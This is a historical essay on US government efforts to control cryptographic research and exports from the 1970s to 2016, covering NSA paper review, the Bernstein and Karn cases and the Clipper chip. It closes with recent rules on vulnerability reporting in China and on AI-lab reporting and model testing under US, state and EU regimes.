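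Hellman answered that most important foreign governments already had secure equipment, so keeping public ciphers weak would protect little intelligence. He cited the historian David Kahn's estimate that the NSA could read only 4 per cent of the messages it intercepted. As the world's most computerised country, the United States also had the most to lose if its banks and businesses used poor encryption. Davida objected to the idea of a narrow core. He told the House committee that theory and application are often almost the same in computer science, and that someone with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine overnight.

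Inman also assured the committee that the government or its collaborators had already examined every idea the outsiders had produced. The committee pointed out that nobody without a clearance could check this. He was at least right about public-key cryptography, which mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, had discovered in secret several years before Diffie and Hellman. But the committee had reason to be wary of claims it couldn't examine. In the 1971 case over the secret history of the Vietnam War, an earlier NSA director sent a judge a decoded North Vietnamese message as the worst example of what publication would expose, and a *Washington Post* reporter then found the same text in a published volume of Senate hearings.

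### The study group and its guidelines

Inman's call for talks and the row over Davida's order led the American Council on Education, a universities' association, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Baum, the former Milwaukee chancellor, chaired the group, which first met in March 1980. Its members included Davida, representatives of the main mathematics and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel.

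The NSA's lawyer asked the members to accept provisionally and on faith that open research in cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without committing to adopt one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who edited the journal *Cryptologia* and attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had been NSA consultants.

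In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional as a prior restraint on private scientists' cryptographic ideas. It thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the government kept it private until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. The study group's public members still had not received copies by mid-September, so they were negotiating without knowing how weak the government's own lawyers considered its existing powers.

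Under a draft from that autumn, review was only partly voluntary. Authors would choose whether to submit their papers, but if the NSA objected and no agreement followed, a panel of five people with security clearances would advise the agency on whether the government should try to block publication. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three. The guidelines of February 1981 proposed voluntary prepublication review by the NSA, which could suggest changes or deletions, or ask an author not to publish.

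Davida dissented, calling the NSA's efforts to control cryptography "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful". He thought electronic spying on private companies endangered the country more than open research did, and that the NSA would stay effective only if the field could progress.

By 1982 researchers had submitted 35 papers for review, and the NSA had asked for changes in two of them. By the start of 1988 the total had passed 500, but the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". Landau reports that at least one researcher withheld work at the NSA's request. These figures do not include papers that researchers chose not to submit or never wrote.

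### The Army and the Israeli proof

The guidelines did not cover patents. In July 1986 Adi Shamir, by then at Israel's Weizmann Institute, and his colleagues Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat applied for an American patent. Their method, a kind of "zero-knowledge proof", was a practical way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identified them.

In a simplified version, a smart card holds a secret number *s*. A public register lists a large number *n*, whose factors nobody knows, and a number *I* for which

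I × s² = 1 (mod n)

where "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The card picks a random number *r* and sends its square to the shop's terminal. The terminal then makes a random choice and asks for either *r* or *r × s*. It can check the first answer by squaring it. It can check the second by squaring it and multiplying by *I*, which cancels *s²* and should leave *r²*. An impostor can prepare for one question, but needs *s* to be ready for both, and so has an even chance of getting caught each time. After twenty rounds the chance of escaping is less than one in a million. The card never reveals *s*, because it uses a new *r* in every round.

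The application mentioned "potential military applications", which obliged the Patent Office to show it to the defence agencies. The Army asked for a secrecy order, and the Patent Office imposed it on 6 January 1987, three days before the end of the same six-month period that had run out in Nicolai's case. Shamir and his colleagues had to warn every American who had learned of the work and give the Commissioner of Patents the names of the foreigners who had.

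By then they had lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a congress of mathematicians in Berkeley, and had submitted a paper to a conference in New York. Shamir asked the conference's programme committee what to do, and word spread. Scientists at Bell Labs and a *New York Times* reporter preparing a story called the NSA. According to Landau, the government rescinded the order within two days of these calls, though nobody officially told Shamir for another month and a half.

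The official reason for removing the order was that the inventors were not American. Defence officials said that the Army would never have asked for the order if it had known this, or had known that the work was already public. Shamir believed that the NSA had intervened to remove the order, and thanked its staff at the conference in May. The agency declined to comment. Landau thinks the order would probably have been removed anyway, and that the NSA wanted to preserve its comfortable relations with researchers. If Landau is right, paper review had given the agency a reason to oppose secrecy, because researchers were voluntarily sending it hundreds of papers and might have stopped after a public fight over an order it had never wanted.

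### Merkle's paper

The NSA was less accommodating in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently on stage at Cornell, was now working for Xerox and had designed ciphers that ran fast in software. Xerox sent his paper on them to the NSA before publication. The agency asked the company not to publish it, citing national security, and Xerox complied.

However, one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for free access to cryptography. In July 1989 Gilmore posted it to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes. Readers around the world could copy it at once. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

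The NSA's request did not legally bind Xerox or Gilmore. Xerox, which would need export licences to sell the ciphers abroad and had other business with the government, complied. The NSA had no leverage over Gilmore, who had never agreed to the guidelines and had nothing to sell.

### Why researchers cooperated

Sending a paper to the NSA placed very little burden on an academic. The agency returned 33 of the first 35 papers without asking for changes, and authors could refuse the changes it did request. If it had objected to half of the papers, many researchers would presumably have stopped submitting them.

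The threat of legislation probably mattered more at the start. Inman had warned that the NSA might seek a new law if the two sides could not agree, and researchers who had read Meyer's letter had some reason to take this seriously. The failure of Inman's bill and the Justice Department's opinion suggest the threat was weak, but the academics had little way of knowing that in 1980. The threat is a much less convincing explanation for the hundreds of papers that arrived later in the decade, when Congress had still passed no such law.

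Some authors had withdrawn articles under pressure even before there were guidelines. In 1980 Deavours told the House subcommittee about three articles that *Cryptologia* had lost after the NSA intervened. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew one on breaking an obsolete cipher machine, evidently after a visit from NSA staff. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, dropped another after somebody put pressure on their superiors. The third was Deavours's own, about how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had voluntarily sent it to the NSA and asked for a reply within about two weeks. Three months later an official asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours said he was willing to agree but "wanted a decent reason".

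It is harder to judge how much dangerous work reached the NSA. Authors chose what to submit, so the most worried or most defiant could withhold their papers. Hellman thought researchers facing restrictions on publishing would give a hundred talks before submitting anything. On the other hand, Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted the new encryption much more slowly than the agency expected, so its losses were smaller than he had feared. There may have been few papers in the 1980s that the NSA badly wanted to stop.

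The best explanation therefore seems to be that the treatment was mild and the stakes were low, and that the threat of a law helped to start the system. Merkle's paper is a single case, but it is the clearest known example of the NSA trying to suppress a valuable new cipher through review, and the attempt failed as soon as one person disagreed. Inman recalled that the arrangement eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. While it lasted, its main value to the NSA may have been the chance to read the papers, since, as Landau remarked, it is much easier to keep up with competitors who send you their papers.

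## Encryption as a controlled export, 1976 to 2016

The NSA advised on the export licences that Xerox would have needed to sell Merkle's ciphers abroad. From the late 1970s until 2000, export law was the American government's main means of controlling privately designed encryption. Officials could use it whenever encryption was exported, even if no patent application or research grant was involved, and they came to define exports very broadly.

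### Ciphers on the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the president designate "defense articles", which nobody may export without permission. Presidents have delegated this to the State Department, whose Munitions List included cryptographic devices and speech scramblers as "Auxiliary Military Equipment", a category that made sense when armies and embassies were almost the only customers. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, explains that an item belonged on the list if it was "inherently military in character", whatever the buyer meant to do with it. DES was therefore a munition once somebody built it into a device for sale abroad, although the government had published it as a civilian standard. The trade was small at first. American companies exported $800,000 worth of cryptographic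 devices in fiscal 1978, nearly all for private telephone calls, and $1.8 million worth in 1979.

Until 1983 every sale needed its own licence. The exporter told the State Department what it was selling, to whom and for what use. The NSA assessed the technology, and the department then considered foreign policy. The department could take as long as it liked and refuse on very general grounds. The sales contract had to bind the buyer to any limits on use or resale, and an exporter who made no reasonable effort to enforce them could face prosecution.

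The Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods was much less burdensome for exporters. Commerce had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent. After one review, a company could usually sell a product without asking again.

An exporter could get a product moved from one list to the other through a commodity jurisdiction request, which the State Department decided with the NSA's advice. By the early 1990s the department generally released products with 40-bit keys, and it automatically released those that only checked passwords or detected tampering. Products for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength. The department classified most other products that kept messages secret as munitions.

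The National Research Council concluded that export licensing had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent for ever. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, since any company that wanted to export had to explain its product in detail. The same agency benefited from both the delay and the disclosures.

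### Asking about Snuffle

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a cipher he called Snuffle. Snuffle turned any one-way hash function into a cipher. Such a function reduces any input to a short output from which nobody can work back to the input. Programmers use these functions to check whether a file has changed, and the export rules did not restrict them. In Snuffle, the sender hashes the secret key together with text that is already scrambled, and uses the result to scramble the next characters. The receiver, who has the same key and scrambled text, can compute the same result and undo the scrambling.

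Bernstein thought it was absurd to control the export of ciphers but not hash functions, and he wrote Snuffle partly to make that point, according to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), the appeal ruling in the case that followed. The program took up less than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone supplied a hash function.

The State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that Bernstein would need a licence to export the program or even the academic paper describing it. In its letter, the department called Snuffle a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm which is not incorporated into a finished software product". Being unfinished seems to have counted against Snuffle, since finished software of the kind sold in shops got easier treatment.

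Publishing on the internet counted as exporting, and explaining the work to a foreign student could too. Bernstein wrote to the department repeatedly asking what he could teach or discuss, but learned little, and sued in February 1995. For about three years, an official letter had appeared to place his academic paper under the same export controls as tanks and body armour. In June 1995, the department explained that its ruling had covered the program and some instructions in English, but not the paper.

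### A book and a disk

On 12 February 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography*, Bruce Schneier's textbook, could be freely exported. The final part of the book prints the source code of several ciphers, which is the form of a program that people write and read. Eighteen days later, the department ruled that the book was free to leave the country, but that this didn't apply to the disks that readers could order from the author.

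A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code as the book, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, records that Karn appealed twice within the department and lost for the second time in June 1995, fifteen months after asking. The government treated the two differently because a foreign buyer could use the disk at once but would have to type or scan the book's pages. Karn conceded that the book took more time and effort, though any government could have had someone type in the code.

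The Munitions List covered encryption software whether or not anyone asked about it, so both men would have been restricted even if they had kept quiet. But asking did change their position. The rule was vague and most programmers had never read it, while the ruling was a specific prohibition addressed to one person. Violating the Act is a crime only if the violation is wilful, and someone with a letter from the State Department can hardly plead ignorance.

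The inventors also partly created this pattern themselves. Bernstein had designed Snuffle to expose an inconsistency, and Karn's two requests look very much like preparation for a lawsuit. People who expect a refusal and want to challenge it are bound to be overrepresented among the famous cases. Companies asked about far more products, and many got the answer they wanted, particularly if they had already shortened their keys to 40 bits.

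### Whether code is speech

The government's own lawyers had doubted this use of export law since the Justice Department's opinion of May 1978. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, they objected that the licensing scheme lacked meaningful safeguards for authors. ("ITAR" stands for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules that contain the Munitions List.)

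The lawyers accepted some controls on technical information. The same year a federal appeals court considered the case of Edler Industries, which had sent rocket and missile know-how abroad without a licence. The court avoided the constitutional problem by reading the rules to cover only information closely tied to particular munitions. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed a redraft of the rules. It thought officials could require a licence from a company that helped a foreign firm build weapons, but not from a university lecturer who merely had reason to think that a foreigner in the audience might take the information home. The Office's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) found that the next draft was better but still raised "serious constitutional questions". The State Department then promised to apply the rules as the Edler court had read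 them.

None of this settled the status of software. A cipher's source code explains an idea to programmers, but they can also turn it into a working encryption program with a few keystrokes. The government treated it as a working tool. The Bernstein ruling quotes an NSA recommendation to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas in it.

Judge Charles Richey accepted this in Karn's case in March 1996. He assumed, without deciding, that the code on the disk was speech. He then applied the test the Supreme Court had devised in the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally is valid if the government has the power to make it, if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and if it restricts no more speech than necessary. Richey found that the rule passed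 because officials wanted to stop foreigners from encrypting their messages, not to suppress Karn's opinions. Karn objected that the ciphers were already available abroad. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which a court should not second-guess. He also held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List.

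Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco took the opposite view in Bernstein's case. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech, and in December she ruled that the arms rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department that month, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules. Patel struck those down too, on 25 August 1997, but suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

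In May 1999 the appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to economists' use of graphs. It rejected the argument that even a little "direct functionality" removes constitutional protection. Computers would soon respond to spoken commands, it reasoned, and the government could then license ordinary speech. The decision rested mostly on procedure. The Supreme Court had earlier required any system for licensing speech to provide quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The Commerce rules gave officials 90 days, but they could then refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Appeals within the department had to finish only in "a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials could refuse whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the majority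 considered barely better than no standard.

Nelson, who dissented, accepted that source code could be expressive but thought that programmers didn't use it that way often enough for Bernstein to challenge the whole scheme. The majority answered that nothing in the evidence supported this. The dissent still deserves weight, even though the ruling is now famous, because most source code is written to make a computer do something.

 

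On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the majority's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein revived the suit, but in 2003 Patel dismissed it and told him to come back if officials made a concrete threat. Because the opinion was withdrawn, the best-known statement that code is speech is not binding law anywhere.

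A less publicised case, brought by the Ohio law professor Peter Junger, did produce a lasting appeal ruling. Junger wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about them, and on 4 July it told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It also ruled that a chapter of his textbook could be exported in print, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function outweighed its expression.

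Chief Judge Boyce Martin reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But he added that national security can outweigh that protection, and that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's interest. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. Martin sent the case back for the trial court to examine under the new rules, so no appeals court ever decided whether the danger from encryption was great enough to justify a licence.

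### Zimmermann publishes without asking

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that combined RSA with an ordinary cipher to protect e-mail. He hurried because the Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages. He gave the program to friends without asking anyone for a ruling, and one of them put it on the internet. Copies reached other countries almost immediately.

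The Customs Service began a criminal investigation in early 1993, and a grand jury in California heard evidence about whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without explaining why. They would have had to prove that he wilfully exported a program that somebody else had posted, and a trial would have let a court rule on the doubts the Justice Department had raised in 1978.

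Zimmermann stayed silent but still spent almost three years under threat of prison, which neither Bernstein nor Karn faced. Another programmer, whose statement Bernstein gave the court, had been found in violation for posting an encryption program. But PGP was in use all over the world while Snuffle was held up in correspondence. For an inventor who wanted to spread a cipher, publishing first worked far better than asking, but at a much higher personal risk.

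Zimmermann's company later exploited the distinction between printed and electronic code that Karn had exposed. In 1997 it printed the source code of a new version of PGP in a set of books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned several thousand pages and rebuilt the program. The Commerce Department had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but did not exercise it.

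### Forty bits

Large software companies preferred to bargain. In 1992 their trade group, the Software Publishers Association, agreed with the government that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. The programs had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and any public-key method used to exchange keys could have a modulus (the large number that an attacker on RSA has to factor) of at most 512 bits. The State Department also sent each applicant test data and a key, and checked that the program encrypted the data correctly. It published these terms in its newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

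The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, which was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could break anything it allowed to be exported, and the council's committee pointed out that, by this reasoning, no agreed limit could satisfy customers.

Amateurs soon showed that 40-bit keys gave little protection. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find the key to a test order sent through Netscape's web browser in eight days. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it needed 15 days to try all 1.1 trillion keys and, on average, half that to find the right one. Spread over three years of continuous use, its price came to roughly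 $600 per key, which was too much to spend on reading a stranger's shopping order but very little for a company that wanted to read a competitor's contract bids.

American customers had a legal right to stronger encryption but often didn't get it. Netscape sold a 128-bit version of its browser in shops and offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module everywhere, and American users who wanted stronger encryption had to replace it themselves. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of every product was expensive. Some companies removed more encryption than the law required. One told the committee that it had removed all cryptography from a product, even password protection it could have exported freely.

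### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES, the first such product from a company with a very large sales force. The phone worried the police as well as the NSA, because they couldn't understand an encrypted call even with a warrant to tap it. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. According to the National Research Council, it did so partly to head off a mass market in phones that would defeat wiretaps.

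Clipper used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, U, which the government split into two halves for two different agencies to hold:

U = U₁ ⊕ U₂

Two agencies each held half of the chip's key, U, and neither half alone revealed anything about U. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the key for that call, encrypted with U. An investigator with legal authority could read the serial number, get both halves from the agencies, rebuild U and recover the call's key.

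The receiving Clipper chip worked only if the checksum was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, realised that the 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 40 minutes on average, and the user could then make a Clipper-encrypted call that the police couldn't decrypt.

Almost everyone who sent official comments opposed the Clipper chip, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, and AT&T put it in a telephone. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phone. Foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the U.S. government, and criminals could use other encryption.

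AT&T's public announcement prompted officials to offer a substitute, although the company had made no confidential report and had not asked for a ruling. Officials later used export permission to promote the same idea. In 1995 they proposed to allow the export of software with keys of up to 64 bits if a government-approved party held a copy of each key. Companies showed little enthusiasm, though some looked for compromises. IBM's Lotus sold an international version of its Notes program with 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could recover them. This left the NSA with 40 bits to search, compared with 64 for anyone else.

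### From the State Department to Commerce

President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. Commerce could license 56-bit products for two years if their makers promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. Encryption remained controlled even if it was already public, came from basic research or had foreign equivalents, although any of these exempted ordinary software. Posting an encryption program on a website still counted as an export unless the author prevented foreigners from accessing it.

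Little changed for Karn's disk when jurisdiction over encryption exports moved from the State Department to Commerce. An appeals court sent his case back because of the transfer, and Karn had to ask Commerce for a fresh ruling. Lewis, the official who replied, relied on the copy of the disk that Karn had already given the State Department and defended the new rules as constitutional. The disk remained under export control, but Karn could now appeal and get a decision within 45 days. Commerce would use export law against Anthropic's models in 2026.

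The government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In September 1999 it announced that it would relax the controls much further, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. Anyone could post publicly available source code if they sent the department a copy or the web address.

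Several pressures had built up by then, and it is hard to say which mattered most. A majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove the controls, the software industry was growing quickly, and European governments were relaxing their own rules. The government had also just lost the Bernstein appeal. It announced its decision two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling, so officials were planning to loosen the controls while the ruling still stood.

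The remaining controls are mostly reporting requirements. Encryption is still on the Commerce list, and exporters rely on conditional exceptions. In 2010 the department let companies classify many products themselves and report them yearly, and in 2016 it abolished a separate registration. Amendments in 2021 ended the yearly report for most mass-market products and required a notice for public source code only if it uses non-standard cryptography. These notices go to both Commerce and the NSA. Bernstein would probably still have to e-mail one about Snuffle, but he wouldn't have to wait for an answer. Makers of more sensitive items, such as some network equipment and code-breaking tools, must still request a classification and generally wait 30 days, and some must report their sales twice a year.

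### What the controls achieved

Critics of the export controls counted encryption products to show that customers who disliked American restrictions could buy elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had identified 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 made outside the United States, in 35 countries, and found that at least 167 of them used strong ciphers. In 2016 Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar found 865 products, 546 of them foreign, and made the same point in arguing against compulsory back doors.

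These counts are limited evidence of how well foreign buyers could protect themselves. The first survey was based on actual copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed, and the National Research Council found serious mistakes just by reading the brochures. One British product accepted a key one character long. A Danish one used DES with eight typed characters, and a user who chose only lower-case letters would have about 209 billion possible keys, fewer than with the widely mocked 40-bit software. The committee didn't think American security products were any better on average. The foreign count was lower in 2016 than in 1999, but the surveys used different methods, so they can't show a trend.

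More importantly, a long list of products doesn't show what people used. Officials wanted to keep strong encryption out of the ordinary software that most foreign businesses, minor officials and criminals used without thinking about security. They had never expected to keep ciphers from a major power, which would design its own. The controls had a real effect on ordinary software. American companies accounted for over half of world sales of information technology, and in January 1996 a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council accepted that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Judged by the government's own aims, a delay of several years was a success, even though many strong products appeared later.

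The share of the delay that the controls caused is much less certain. The committee noted that Americans hardly used encryption either, though they could buy whatever they liked. Events after 2000 support its caution. Browsers could then use strong encryption everywhere, but encrypted connections did not account for half of the pages that Firefox users loaded until around the start of 2017. Cost, inconvenience and indifference held encryption back for longer than the export rules had. The value of the messages the NSA read in the meantime is secret, so outsiders cannot work out whether the controls did more good than harm.

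The estimates of the cost aren't much firmer. In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company executives, predicted losses of up to $60 billion in sales and 200,000 jobs by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that supported Bernstein in court, predicted that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Both forecasts came from opponents of the policy, and the government abandoned the controls before anyone could check the predictions. The National Research Council committee's recommendation that policy should promote the wide use of encryption didn't depend on these forecasts, because its aim was to better protect individuals, businesses and the government.

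Researchers at INRIA and elsewhere discovered one harmful effect of the export controls only in 2015. Web servers and browsers had kept the old export-grade settings long after anyone needed them, and an attacker could switch them back on. In the attack, called FREAK, someone who controls the network alters a browser's opening message so that it appears to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug makes the browser accept it. The attacker could factor such a key in several hours for about $100 of rented computing, and many servers kept the same key for long periods. When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

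Logjam, announced two months later, was a similar attack on the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a key. This time the fault was in the protocol itself, so the attack could work even against a browser without bugs. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, and after a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, including sites for American users, to whom the 512-bit limit had never legally applied.

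## New reporting to governments on software flaws and AI capabilities, 2021 to May 2026

The surviving American encryption controls mostly require companies to tell the government what they have made. China has a much stricter duty to report software flaws, which are mistakes in code that an attacker can exploit. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that since September 2021 companies doing business in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and they may not release code that demonstrates an attack. The security company Mandiant found that American flaws took about nine days to fix in 2018 and 2019. If Chinese repairs take anywhere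 near as long, the ministry learns of most flaws while attackers can still use them. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still describes the 48-hour deadline as current law.

The best-known penalty concerned Log4j, a free program that many companies had built into their software. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported a severe flaw in Log4j to its maintainer, the Apache Software Foundation, on 24 November 2021. Telling the maintainer is considered good practice in most countries. According to Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard about the flaw 15 days later from another security organisation. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud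 as a threat-intelligence partner for six months.

That punishment was mild for a company of Alibaba's size, but it suggested a broad reading of the rule. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so companies apparently have to report flaws even in software they only use. Unlike the American officials who had tried to stop Davida and Shamir from telling other people about their work, the Chinese ministry punished a company for failing to report to it.

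### Where the Chinese reports go

The rule requires the ministry to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. It does not name the intelligence services as recipients, but Cary and Del Rosso found that the partners with access to CNCERT/CC's database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a contractor for the Chinese army. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making American companies report flaws to the US civilian cyber defence agency, then telling the CIA and the NSA to become that agency's partners.

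*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, states outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. This is probably true, but the public evidence about the 2021 rule is circumstantial. Only Chinese nationals can log in to the reporting platform, so Cary and Del Rosso could establish who belonged to the system but not which reports each member could open. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule began and called the rule a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. A 2017 analysis found signs that Chinese intelligence delayed publishing serious flaws in order to use them, but it covered an older database that the Ministry of State Security ran itself.

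That older database also makes Microsoft's figures harder to interpret. By 2023 it had 151 member companies, which together had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year as a condition of membership. Chinese hackers may therefore have had plenty of new flaws even without the 48-hour rule.

There are also signs that the reports don't reach the companies that could fix the flaws. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company that obeyed the rule told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports about its own products in return. This evidence doesn't show that any particular flaw reported by a company was later used in an attack, though it would be surprising if intelligence officers with access to the database ignored it.

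### American labs and the Commerce Department

American AI labs began with voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. According to the White House, the companies agreed to test their systems before release and to share information on managing risks with governments and others. This information covered good practice and attempts to get round safeguards, which is quite different from a private report on what a particular unreleased model can do.

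President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses dual-use exports, collected the reports. In September 2024 the bureau proposed making them quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. There is no publicly known case of the bureau using a report to restrict a lab.

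The testing agreements continued after the change of president. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024 with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026 the department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it had also renegotiated the first two agreements to fit Trump's policies. All of the agreements allow officials to test models before and after release.

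Companies can leave whenever they like, and no law lets the centre delay a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Labs have joined partly to avoid "more draconian steps", people at leading AI companies told Axios for *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Cryptographers who agreed in the early 1980s to send their papers to the NSA had a similar reason.

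The people receiving the labs' information have changed since 2024. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that in about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. By October, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to have three of its senior staff report to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that White House attention might bring it more than its current $10 million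 a year.

A lab might welcome the end of publication because its weaknesses no longer become public, but outsiders also can't see what officials do with the results. A lab that dislikes the new arrangement can withdraw from its agreement, though the testers will still have the knowledge they gained.

### State and European channels

California, New York and the European Union have written reporting channels into law or official codes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act itself requires reports of serious incidents.

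| Channel | What a lab reports | Recipient | Time allowed for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally; serious safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
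| EU code | A report on each of the riskiest models before release; serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The European model report is the fullest, since it has to describe what the model can do, what risks it poses and what the lab has done about them. But it is due only when the lab is about to put the model on the market. California's summaries, normally quarterly, also cover models that a lab uses only internally and may never sell.

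California exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests, and its emergency office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. The office may forward incident reports to other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. The forwarding provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. New York amended its Act in March 2026 to follow California's more closely, and the state's new office will publish yearly reports. In Europe, the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but they may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it.

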